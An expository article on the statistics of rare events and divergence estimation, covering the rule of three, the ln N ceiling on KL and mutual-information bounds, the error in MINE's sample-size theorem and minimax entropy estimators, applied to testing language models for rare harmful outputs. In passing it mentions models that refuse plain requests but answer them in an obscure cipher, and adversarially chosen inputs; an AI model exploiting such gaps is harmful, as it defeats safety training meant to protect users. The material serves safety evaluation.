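# Statistical limits on estimating divergences, and what they imply for training AI systems to avoid rare harms

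## Samples, rare events and divergences

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers usually have to estimate both from a finite sample, and there are proven limits on how well this can be done. Developers who want an AI system never to cause some rare, serious harm seem to face a similar difficulty. Suppose a language model gives dangerous output on one input in a million, and its developer tests it on a hundred thousand inputs and sees nothing wrong. What can the developer conclude about the failure, and what could the model learn about it if trained on those same inputs?

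### Samples and estimators

Samples are independent when they all come from one fixed distribution and no draw affects another. Coin tosses are independent, and so are requests that a tester picks at random from a large log. Successive messages in one conversation are not, because each depends on the one before it.

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. Its bias is the gap between the truth and the average guess over repeated samples. Its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. For a failure probability p, the obvious estimator is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, n. It has no bias, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n.

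When failures are rare, an unbiased estimate of their probability can still be far off. Suppose the true probability p is 10^-6 and the developer tests n = 10,000 inputs. In about 99 repeats of the test out of 100, the developer sees no failures and reports zero. In the other one, the developer reports a rate of at least one in ten thousand, which is at least a hundred times too high. The average over many repeats is p, but no single report is close to it. To bring the typical error (the square root of the variance) down to a tenth of p, the developer would need about a hundred million inputs, enough to produce about a hundred failures.

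A confidence level describes the procedure used to compute a bound. The tester computes a 95% upper bound from the sample using a rule that, whatever the true value is, gives a number at or above it at least 95% of the time over repeated samples.

### What zero failures can show

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a model's failure probability as the chance that a random input from a given distribution leads to an output with a given yes-or-no property.

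If an event has probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−np), which depends only on np, the expected number of occurrences. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use a version of this formula that they call the outlier risk lemma: if an event has probability at most 1/N, then N samples (N ≥ 2) all miss it with probability at least 1/4. When the event's probability is exactly 1/N, the chance of missing it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. A million independent tests therefore have about a 37% chance of never producing a one-in-a-million failure.

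The same formula gives an upper limit on p after n trials without a failure. The 95% confidence limit excludes every value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The limit satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming zero mortality in their series of keyhole operations. In drug safety, the rule gives an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved effect than the real one. This is to be expected,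 because the true rate may be far below the upper limit.

For a model whose true failure probability is 10^-6, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Random inputs tested | Chance of seeing no failure | 95% upper bound if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 36.8% | 3 in 1 million |
| 3 million | 5.0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 3 in 10 million |

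In the last row the bound would be false, but a developer would see such a run only about once in 22,000 attempts. The first row is more troubling, because a developer should expect a clean run of 10,000 whether the failure probability is 10^-6 or 10^-10. When the probability is well below 1/n, the observed rate is almost always zero, so, as Wu and Hilton point out, it cannot distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. In a service that handles a hundred million requests a day, the model would fail about 100 times a day at 10^-6 and about once in a hundred days at 10^-10, while the ceiling of 3 in 10,000 allows for 30,000 failures a day. Someone who wants 95% confidence that a model will average less than one failure over its next N uses must first run about 3N tests without a failure.

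All of this assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Wu and Hilton give two reasons to care about failures too rare to show up in training. A system may receive far more inputs in use than in training, and the inputs may change, most sharply when an adversary chooses them. The 3/n bound covers only the first case. Against an adversary, the probability of the failing inputs under the test distribution may have little to do with how often they occur in use.

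The same formula applies to what a model can learn from random training data. A training set of 100,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of including any from a set with probability one in a million. If it includes none, two models that differ only on that set have exactly the same training loss, so there is no direct reason in the data to prefer either. The trained model's behaviour on that set then depends on how it generalises from other inputs, which may turn out well or badly.

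### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Information theory starts with a measure of how surprising an event is. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) sets out a few natural conditions on this measure, such as that an event that is sure to happen has zero surprise, and shows that the only function that meets them is −log p, where p is the event's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

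Entropy is average surprise, H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats, since its tosses are mostly predictable. Suppose we estimate the fair coin's entropy by tossing it twice and putting the observed frequencies into the formula. Half the time the two tosses agree and the estimate is zero; otherwise it is 0.693 nats. The estimate is biased, because it averages 0.347 nats, half the true value.

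KL divergence compares two distributions, p and q, over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The density ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times as likely an outcome x is under p as under q. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over draws from p. Suppose coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 60%. Heads has a density ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and tails 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The divergence of A from B is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 = 0.226 nats. The divergence of B from A is 0.311 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that it is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) notes that it is infinite when q gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under p.

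Mutual information is also a KL divergence. It compares the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent but each kept its own frequencies. For example, if the result of a fair coin toss is sent down a line that flips it 10% of the time, the two matching pairs (heads sent and heads received, tails sent and tails received) have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatched pairs 0.05 each. Under independence, all four would have probability 0.25. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats. Subtracting entropies gives the same number, because the toss has 0.693 nats of entropy and 0.325 remain once the received result is known. Mutual information can easily be large when the variables can take many values. A random string of 100 bits and a perfect copy of it share 100 bits of mutual information, or 69 nats.

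### The divergence of a rare event

Rare events and divergences meet in a short identity. To condition a distribution on an event, discard every outcome outside the event and scale up the rest until the probabilities again sum to one. If the event has probability p, the scaling factor is 1/p. Every outcome that remains is thus exactly 1/p times as likely as before, so the density ratio is 1/p throughout. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, and the average of a constant is the constant:

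D(P conditioned on the event ‖ P) = ln(1/p).

If a fair die is conditioned on landing five or six, the divergence of the resulting distribution from the original is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. For the model that fails on one input in a million, the divergence of the distribution of failing inputs from the distribution of all inputs is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The divergence in the reverse direction is infinite, because the distribution of failing inputs gives probability zero to every harmless input.

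Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, state the identity as a corollary of a more general theorem. They tentatively trace its first explicit use to the information theorist Imre Csiszár and remark that, though simple, it proved very useful in Katalin Marton's work on concentration of measure.

The figure of 13.8 nats is also a minimum. Among all distributions that stay entirely inside an event, conditioning the original distribution on that event gives the smallest divergence from it. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) proves this by splitting the divergence into ln(1/p), where p is the event's original probability, and a remainder that is zero only for the conditioned distribution. An attacker who sends only failing inputs therefore produces traffic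 at least 13.8 nats from normal. If the attacker repeats a single prompt whose normal probability is 10^-9, the divergence is 20.7 nats.

The missed-event formula fits the same identity when the "outcome" is a whole sample, the case treated in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026). If an event requires each of n independent draws to land in some set F, the divergence of the conditioned sample from an ordinary one is −n ln P(F). Let F be the inputs on which the model behaves well, so that P(F) = 1 − p. The divergence is then −n ln(1 − p), or very nearly np. At p = 10^-6, each clean draw contributes about a millionth of a nat, so a million draws give about one nat and three million give about three. Three nats is approximately ln 20, where the rule of three places its 95% boundary.

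A failure that lies 13.8 nats away takes about e^13.8, or a million, random draws to find. Doubling the divergence to 27.6 nats squares the number of draws, to a trillion. If n trials bring no failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 3/n, so the failing inputs, if there are any, lie more than ln(n/3) nats from normal inputs. Each tenfold increase in testing raises this lower bound by only 2.3 nats, and the bound always stays below ln n. This matches the scale of a general result by McAllester and Stratos, who proved that a guaranteed lower bound on KL divergence from N samples cannot exceed about ln N when nothing limits the shape of the distributions.

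### Measuring and changing are different tasks

Measuring a divergence, measuring a failure probability, and changing what a model does on rare inputs are different tasks, and each can be easy in cases where another is infeasible. They are easy to confuse because one formula links them.

If the distributions of two large document collections are hundreds of nats apart, no realistic sample would certify that figure without further assumptions. But if one document in ten contains a telephone number, a few hundred documents are enough to measure that rate to within a few percentage points, however large the divergence is.

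A failure probability can also be easy to calculate when finding an example of the failure is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. No feasible computation can find an input that produces a chosen hash. Treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 2^-256, around 10^-77, which by the identity puts the inputs that produce it 177 nats from normal. Both numbers come from reasoning about how the function works, without sampling. They depend on the assumption of randomness, and they would not help a developer find such an input to train on.

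Developers can change a model's behaviour without first measuring how often it fails. If the harmful output is one specific word, a filter can remove it, however rare it is. If the model refuses dangerous requests in plain English but answers them in an obscure cipher, a developer who thinks of this can write 500 such requests, pair each with a refusal and train on them. The formula (1 − p)^n does not apply to those 500 examples, because they were not drawn at random from ordinary traffic. The training may work very well, but ordinary testing would still not show whether the failure probability had fallen from 10^-6 to 10^-8 or to 10^-12.

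Wu and Hilton observe that a developer with an estimate of the failure probability could train the model to make that estimate smaller. Importance sampling is one way to get the estimate. It draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the failure more often, then reweights each draw by its density ratio. The number of draws needed depends on a divergence. Training on the failures found this way is essentially adversarial training, the established practice of searching for inputs that make a model fail and adding them to the training data.

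A limit on measuring divergences from random samples therefore restricts safety training only to the extent that the training depends on such samples. A developer who can name a failure or search for it does not have to rely on them. If nobody has thought of the failure and no search has found it, the developer has only random data, in which one input in a million is relevant, and whatever the model generalises from the other inputs.

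## Limits on estimating divergences without assumptions

McAllester and Stratos showed that N samples are not enough to certify a KL divergence of more than about ln N nats, which is about 13.8 nats for a million samples. This limit applies to any method that gives distribution-free bounds, meaning bounds whose confidence level holds for every possible distribution. The proof needs little more than the missed-event formula.

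### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

Someone who has only samples cannot compute a KL divergence directly from its definition, because samples do not come labelled with their probabilities. In 1983 the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published a formula that needs only averages. Let f be any bounded function that gives each outcome a score. Then

D(p‖q) ≥ E_p[f(x)] − ln E_q[e^f(x)],

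where E_p and E_q are averages over draws from p and from q.

The proof uses a new distribution r(x) = q(x)e^f(x)/Z, where Z = E_q[e^f(x)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Then ln[r(x)/q(x)] = f(x) − ln Z, so the right-hand side of the formula is the average of ln[r(x)/q(x)] over draws from p. Subtracting this from D(p‖q) leaves the average of ln[p(x)/r(x)] over the same draws, which is D(p‖r) and so never negative. The two sides are equal when r equals p, which happens when f is the logarithm of the density ratio p(x)/q(x), plus any constant.

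The second term is hard to estimate because rare inputs can dominate its average. For the model that fails on one input in a million, let q be the distribution of all inputs and p the distribution of failing inputs, so the true divergence is 13.8 nats. Let f be 20 on failing inputs and 0 on all others. The first term is then 20. In the second term, the average of e^f is about 1 + 10^-6 × e^20, or 486, and its logarithm is 6.2. The formula correctly gives 13.8 nats, but the failing inputs, which are one in a million, contribute 485 of the 486.

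When the averages are estimated from samples, the result depends almost entirely on failing inputs, which the sample probably lacks. A sample of 100,000 ordinary inputs has a 90.5% chance of containing no failing input. If it contains none, the sample average of e^f is exactly 1, its logarithm is zero, and the estimate is 20 nats. With a score of 100 instead of 20, the estimate would be 100 nats. If the sample contains one failing input, the estimate with a score of 20 drops to 11.5 nats.

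McAllester and Stratos use this to argue informally for a ceiling on the estimate. Suppose the scores run from 0 to F. The estimate is highest, at F, when every draw from p scores F and every draw from q scores 0. Yet outcomes with a total probability of 1/N under q could also score F, and N draws would miss them all with probability at least 1/4. In that case the true average of e^f is at least e^F/N. A bound that holds with high confidence has to allow for this, so it cannot exceed F − ln(e^F/N), which is ln N.

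### The ln N theorem

The limit also applies to lower bounds on KL divergence that do not use the logarithm of an average, because McAllester and Stratos prove it for every possible method.

The theorem assumes that the statistician knows p exactly but knows q only through N independent draws, with N at least 2. Let B be any rule that turns p and the sample into a number, and suppose that for every pair p and q, B is at most D(p‖q) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then for every pair, B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

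To prove it, fix p and q and mix a 1/N share of p into q:

q′ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under q′ as under p, so the density ratio p(x)/q′(x) never exceeds N. D(p‖q′) is the average logarithm of that ratio under p, so it is at most ln N, however far p is from the original q.

The guarantee on B covers every pair, including p and q′, so when the sample comes from q′, B exceeds ln N with probability at most δ.

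One way to draw from q′ is to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 1/N, then draw from p on heads and from q on tails. All N tosses come up tails with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4. When they do, the sample consists of N draws from q, so B exceeds ln N with the same probability as on a sample from q. Call this probability a. On a sample from q′, B therefore exceeds ln N with probability at least a/4. This cannot be more than δ, so a is at most 4δ.

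A bound with 99% confidence therefore stays at or below ln N at least 96% of the time. The proof requires the guarantee to hold for every pair of distributions. A rule that always answers "50 nats" is correct for any two distributions that are 50 nats apart, and no theorem rules it out. It fails the guarantee because it is wrong about other pairs, and the statistician cannot tell from the sample which kind of pair they have.

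The ceiling could not be much lower, because N tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the divergence is at least ln(N/3), which is only 1.1 nats below the ceiling.

The limit also depends on which distribution the statistician knows. Let q be the distribution of strings of 100 fair coin tosses, so that each string has probability 2^-100. Suppose that 100 draws from an unknown distribution p all give the all-heads string. By the rule of three, that string has a probability of at least 97% under p, at 95% confidence. D(p‖q) is then above 67 nats, far more than ln 100, which is about 4.6. The theorem does not apply because the statistician knows q exactly and samples p.

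The ceiling still holds when the statistician can only sample both distributions, because not knowing p cannot make estimation easier. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem for this case and concludes that a tight lower bound on mutual information needs a sample size exponential in the mutual information. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues were concerned with systems that learn to represent video by maximising such a bound. The mutual information between successive frames grows with the number of objects in the scene, and they argue that these systems often capture only a few of the objects.

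### Entropy and mutual information

Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the theorem applies to it, but in a setting where the statistician knows the joint distribution of the two variables completely and has only samples of each variable on its own. McAllester and Stratos call this setting awkward and give a separate argument, based on entropy, that does not assume the statistician knows any distribution.

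For discrete variables, the mutual information of X and Y cannot exceed the entropy of X, because knowing Y can at most remove all uncertainty about X. A guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. Dividing continuous variables into bins gives a mutual information that approaches the true value from below as the bins become finer. A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds for mutual information in the discrete case therefore also applies to continuous variables.

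If the names of the outcomes mean nothing, all a sample shows about entropy is how many outcomes appear once, how many appear twice, and so on. The entropy theorem concerns lower bounds computed from these counts. If, for every distribution, such a bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, then for N ≥ 50 and any k ≥ 2 the bound is at most ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k.

The proof again builds a second distribution that cannot be distinguished from the first using the sample. It starts by ordering the outcomes from most to least probable. If there are fewer than 2kN² of them, the entropy is below ln(2kN²) and the result follows. Otherwise, the second distribution keeps the probabilities of the first kN² outcomes and spreads all the remaining probability evenly over the next kN². It has only 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), however large the original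 entropy is.

Only the tail has changed, and in both distributions every outcome in the tail has probability at most 1/(kN²). A sample of N draws contains about N²/2 pairs, and the two draws in a pair are the same tail outcome with probability at most 1/(kN²). The chance of any repeat in the tail is therefore about 1/(2k) or less. The same calculation explains the birthday paradox, in which 23 people form 253 pairs, enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. When no tail outcome repeats, the two distributions produce the same counts with the same probabilities. A bound that is safe for the new distribution therefore has to stay low on samples from the original.

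With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, the total chance of an exception is just under 4%, and ln(2kN²) is about 2 ln N + 4.2, which McAllester and Stratos round up to 2 ln N + 5. So if a lower bound on mutual information holds with 99% confidence for every distribution, its value computed from N ≥ 50 samples is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 96%.

Most estimators use the sampled values as well as the counts, and a variant of the argument covers them too. Draw a list of N² pairs (x, y) from the true distribution, and let a second source pick entries from this list at random, with replacement. The second source has at most N² different values of x, so its mutual information is at most ln N² = 2 ln N. With probability at least 1/2, N picks all land on different entries, in which case they are N independent draws from the true distribution. A lower bound that fails at most 1% of the time for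 every source, including every source built this way, can therefore exceed 2 ln N at most 2% of the time on samples from the true distribution.

| Samples | Ceiling for KL divergence, ln N | Ceiling for mutual information, 2 ln N + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 18.8 nats |
| 1 million | 13.8 nats | 32.6 nats |
| 1 billion | 20.7 nats | 46.4 nats |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 nats | 60.3 nats |

A random string of 100 bits and its perfect copy share 69 nats of information. Without assumptions, even a trillion examples of string and copy would not certify this, because the ceiling reaches 69 nats only at about 90 trillion examples. A person who saw a dozen pairs would correctly guess that the second string is always a copy of the first, but the strings might come from a long but finite list, in which case they share less information than they seem to.

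### The error in MINE's theory

These ceilings contradicted a published theorem. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, had built an estimator called MINE on the Donsker-Varadhan formula. A neural network computes the score f, and training adjusts the network to make the right-hand side of the formula as large as possible on the samples. They proved that the estimate can come as close as desired to the true mutual information, given a suitable network and enough data. They also stated how much data a given network needs. If its scores lie between −M and M, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

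n ≥ 2M² [d ln(16KL√d/ε) + 2dM + ln(2/δ)] / ε².

Here d is the number of parameters in the network, K limits their size, and L limits how sharply the scores respond to them. The error is measured against the best value this network could reach with unlimited data. Scores between −M and M can produce an estimate of at most 2M nats, and n grows only as a power of M, so the formula would allow large values to be estimated from a practical number of samples.

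McAllester and Stratos traced the mistake to how the proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true mean. The bound depends on the range of the quantity averaged. The proof used the range of f, which is at most 2M, but the second term of the Donsker-Varadhan formula averages e^f, which can be as large as e^M. With the correct range, the required sample grows exponentially with M. The convergence proof by Belghazi and colleagues does contain a factor of e^M, but the factor is harmless there because that proof sets no limit on the amount of data.

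Other researchers accepted the formula as stated. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) used it to calculate that a network with 10,000 parameters and M = 1 needs 18,756,256 samples for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. At M = 1 the exponential has little effect, but the estimate cannot exceed 2 nats. Raising M to 35, with the other settings unchanged, allows estimates of up to 70 nats, and the formula then gives about 190 billion samples. But a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information from that many samples cannot exceed 57 nats. The paper also proposed fitting f on one part of the data and evaluating the formula on the rest, which can give valid guarantees from small datasets, but only for small values.

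*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) reports that researchers have since derived finite-sample error bounds for shallow networks with bounded parameters. It also argues that MINE is unlikely to overestimate, because restricting f to what a network can compute only lowers the maximum. This is true in the limit of large samples. With smaller samples, a network can push the estimate far above the true value by giving high scores to outcomes missing from the sample from q, as the score of 100 did in the example above. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

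### Why upper bounds are worse

A lower bound on a divergence can show that two distributions differ, but people concerned with safety usually want to show that they are close. A developer may want to show that the requests a model receives in use resemble those in its tests, or that a model has stayed close to the reference model its training started from. Either claim needs an upper bound on the divergence, and without assumptions about the distributions, no number of samples can give a finite one.

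Let p be the distribution of requests in use, which the developer can only sample, and let q be the test distribution, which we may suppose the developer knows completely. Let U be a rule that computes an upper bound on D(p‖q) from N draws, with confidence of at least 1 − δ for every p. Choose some outcome z that is impossible under q, and mix a small share η of it into p:

p′ = (1 − η) p + η (always z).

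D(p′‖q) is infinite, however small η is, because p′ gives positive probability to z, which q never produces. For its guarantee to hold, U can therefore be finite with probability at most δ on samples from p′. But with probability at least (1 − η)^N, N draws from p′ contain no z and are ordinary draws from p. If a is the probability that U is finite on a sample from p, then a(1 − η)^N is at most δ. This holds for every positive η, and (1 − η)^N approaches 1 as η shrinks to 0, so a is at most δ.

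An upper bound on the divergence that holds with 99% confidence must therefore be infinite at least 99% of the time. This is true for any finite number of samples, even if p and q are identical, whereas lower bounds improve with more data.

Requiring q to give every outcome some probability, as language models usually do for strings of text, does not help much. If q(z) is e^−K, the share η of p's probability at z adds roughly ηK nats to the divergence, which can be arbitrarily large without a known limit on K. A similar argument applies if the developer knows p and has samples of q. Suppose we remove from q a region with so little probability that the sample would probably have missed it. The divergence becomes infinite if p has any probability there.

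Simple methods of fitting a distribution fail in the same way. If someone estimates a distribution by the frequencies in a sample, any possible outcome missing from the sample gets an estimated probability of zero, which makes the divergence of the true distribution from the estimate infinite. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) notes that this method works in the limit of unlimited data but may fail at any finite sample size if some outcome is too rare.

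Suppose a developer compares 100,000 logged requests with the test distribution and finds a perfect match. One real request in a million might still be of a kind that the tests never include, such as a request in a cipher, and the log would probably contain none. The true divergence would then be infinite. How dangerous such requests are depends on how the model responds to them, which the divergence does not measure.

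A failure probability is easier to bound than a KL divergence, and the rule of three is distribution-free. An unseen share η of requests can raise a failure probability by at most η, but it can raise a KL divergence by any amount, because the logarithm of a density ratio has no upper limit. So a developer who cannot certify that use resembles testing can still certify an upper bound on the failure rate by testing on a random sample of real requests. The bound covers only the period and the users from which the sample came.

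The closest published result on upper bounds comes from Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*. They study the average of ln[p₀(x)/p₁(x)] over draws from a third distribution, p\*, which equals D(p₀‖p₁) when p\* is the same as p₀. In their first theorem the statistician knows p₀ and p₁ exactly and has N draws from p\*. Any confidence interval that is valid for every p\* must then have a width of at least

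[D(p₀‖p₁) + D(p₁‖p₀)] / N

with probability at least 1 − 8δ. The proof mixes a 1/N share of p₀ into p\*, then does the same with p₁. The two mixtures have averages that differ by exactly this width, and N draws may well reveal neither change. If the two divergences add up to 200 nats, 10,000 samples leave an interval at least 0.02 nats wide, which is a mild restriction, and Amalanshu and colleagues themselves call the bound weak. They assume throughout that the divergences are finite, so they do not derive the infinite upper bound. Their minimum width does grow without limit, for any fixed N, as p₀ and p₁ move apart.

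A companion theorem covers the reverse case, where the statistician knows p\* and has N draws from each of the other distributions. At the same confidence level, the interval must then be at least [D(p\*‖p₀) + D(p\*‖p₁)]/N wide.

The paper also claims a much stronger result, that with N draws from p\* the width must be at least D(p\*‖p₀) + D(p\*‖p₁) − 2 ln N. This cannot be right in general, because if p₀ and p₁ are the same distribution, the logarithm of their ratio is zero everywhere, and a tiny interval around zero is always correct, however far p\* is from both. The proof relies on the ln N theorem with the known and sampled distributions swapped, and the all-heads example shows that the swapped version is false.

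### What the theorems leave open

All of these results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator without such a guarantee may still be accurate, and McAllester and Stratos propose one. They write mutual information as the entropy of X minus the entropy of X that remains once Y is known, and estimate each entropy with a model trained to predict the data. Comparing this difference-of-entropies estimator with MINE again requires experiments.

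The method rests on cross-entropy, the average of −ln m(x) over draws from the true distribution p, where m(x) is the probability that a model m gives to x. Developers minimise it when they pretrain language models. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of p plus D(p‖m), so it is never below the entropy, and the two are equal when m matches p exactly. A measured cross-entropy therefore leads to an upper bound on entropy, and the ln N ceiling does not apply to this bound. If −ln m(x) always lies between 0 and F, the average over N fresh samples is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. With F = 1,000 nats, a million samples determine the cross-entropy to within 1.6 nats at 99% confidence, even if it is several hundred nats. The developer can enforce the limit F by mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into the model, so that no text has a probability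 too close to zero.

Rare outcomes do little harm here because F limits the effect of each one. But this gives only an upper bound on entropy, since a better model might predict the data more accurately. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks random, but someone who worked out its short starting seed could predict all of it. A lower bound would have to show that no predictor, however capable, could do better, so McAllester and Stratos compare such bounds to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence". The difference between two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, because both cross-entropies may be too high by unknown amounts.

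The theorems also do not apply when the statistician can make assumptions about the distributions. Each proof constructs an alternative distribution that the sample cannot rule out, but an assumption can rule it out in advance. For example, if the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is known to be at most 1,000, the divergence is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, before any sampling. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) derives error rates under a limit on the density ratio for variables with finitely many values, and *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) does so for continuous variables under conditions on their densities. Some assumptions avoid the ceiling only by keeping the estimated quantity below it. As McAllester and Stratos point out, earlier work on efficient entropy estimation assumed fewer possible values than samples, in which case the entropy is already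 below ln N.

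## How much assumptions and known probabilities help

If a variable has only k possible values, its entropy is at most ln k, and a sample of moderate size is enough to measure it. For example, language models build text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token is at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

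### Entropy with k possible outcomes

The naive estimator puts the observed frequencies into the entropy formula, and its estimates are too low on average. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, explain why this bias is the main problem when k is large. An outcome with probability p_i contributes −p_i ln p_i to the entropy. This function curves downwards, so chance variation in the observed frequency lowers the average contribution, by about (1 − p_i)/(2n) for n samples. Each error is tiny, but all k of them point the same way and add up to about (k − 1)/(2n). In the worst case, the squared error of the naive estimator is of order

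k²/n² + (ln k)²/n.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The bias disappears only when n is much larger than k.

Suppose that all 50,000 tokens are equally likely and the sample contains 50,000 draws. The naive estimate of entropy averages 10.25 nats, which is 0.57 too low. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the error, because the estimates typically differ by less than 0.01 nats. A standard correction, due to Miller and Madow, adds (k − 1)/(2n), where k is the number of possible tokens and n is the number of draws. Here it adds 0.5 nats, which removes most of the bias. With only 4,600 draws, the correction is far too large. It adds 5.4 nats to a naive estimate of about 8.4, for a total of 13.8, which is three nats above the highest possible entropy.

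A better estimator starts from a fact about polynomials. Whatever number a statistician computes from the counts, its average over repeated samples is a polynomial in the probabilities. Polynomials therefore have unbiased estimators. For example, if an outcome appears X times in n draws, X(X − 1)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p_i². No polynomial equals −p ln p, whose slope becomes infinite at zero, but a polynomial of degree about ln n comes close to it for small p. Jiao and colleagues use the best such polynomial for outcomes whose observed frequency is below the order of (ln n)/n. For the others they use the naive formula plus 1/(2n). This reduces the worst-case squared error to order

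k²/(n ln n)² + (ln k)²/n,

which is the minimax rate, meaning that no estimator can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. In effect, n samples do the work of n ln n.

The required sample therefore falls from about k to about k/ln k. Gregory and Paul Valiant had earlier proved that a sample of this size is necessary and sufficient. For 50,000 tokens, that is about 4,600 draws, up to a constant factor. At least 45,400 tokens would be missing from the sample, so the statistician would know the entropy fairly well without knowing most of the distribution. Learning the distribution itself takes a sample of order k.

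Stronger assumptions further reduce the number of draws needed. If a statistician knows that all k possible values are equally likely but doesn't know k, they can estimate it from the number of repeated values in the sample. This takes on the order of √k draws, or a few hundred for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Mutual information and KL divergence

The mutual information of X and Y equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is entropy. If X and Y have k possible values each, the pair has k². Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood*, conclude that estimating mutual information takes a sample of order k²/ln k, and that the naive estimator needs order k². They argue that the entropies of X and Y alone take comparatively few samples to estimate, so a method that needed fewer than order k²/ln k samples for mutual information would also estimate the joint entropy with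 fewer, which the entropy theorem rules out.

The naive estimator overstates mutual information because it understates the joint entropy more than the individual entropies. For two independent variables, each uniform over 200 values, the true joint entropy is 10.6 nats, but the naive estimate from 5,000 sampled pairs cannot exceed ln 5,000, or 8.5 nats. The naive estimate of mutual information is therefore about 2 nats or more, although the true value is zero.

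Such errors can change conclusions. Jiao and colleagues simulated seven variables with 200 values each, with one variable linked to the other six. A standard algorithm finds such links by looking for pairs with high mutual information. With the improved estimator, the algorithm recovered every link once the sample exceeded about 5,000, but with the naive estimator it got as many links wrong as possible until the sample exceeded about 25,000.

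Knowing the number of outcomes is not enough to guarantee an accurate estimate of KL divergence. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, prove that without a limit on the density ratio, every estimator has infinite worst-case squared error, even with two outcomes and any number of samples. Suppose p is a fair coin and q is a coin that almost never lands heads. The divergence D(p‖q) is 9.7 nats if q gives heads a probability of 10^-9, and 114 nats if the probability is 10^-100. A million tosses of the second coin would almost certainly contain no heads in either case, so we could not distinguish the two cases from the tosses.

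Suppose instead that p(x)/q(x) never exceeds some number u. With m draws from p and n from q, the minimax squared error is of order

[k/(m ln m) + ku/(n ln n)]² + (ln u)²/m + u/n,

provided that the samples are large enough for estimation to be possible at all and u is at least of order (ln k)². The estimate becomes accurate once m is well above k/ln k and n is well above ku/ln k. The factor u applies only to the draws from q, because an outcome that matters under p may be u times rarer under q. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a density ratio of at most 1,000, the approximate sample sizes, leaving out constant factors, are:

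| Quantity | Naive estimator | Best possible estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one token | 50,000 | 4,600 |
| Mutual information of two tokens | 2.5 billion | 230 million |
| KL divergence: draws from p | 50,000 | 4,600 |
| KL divergence: draws from q | 50 million | 4.6 million |

(For KL divergence, the naive estimator here is a modified version that replaces zero frequencies in the sample from q with 1/n.)

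All these samples are small compared with the trillions of tokens that developers train language models on. But a passage of ten tokens has about 10^47 possible values, so no dataset comes near k/ln k samples.

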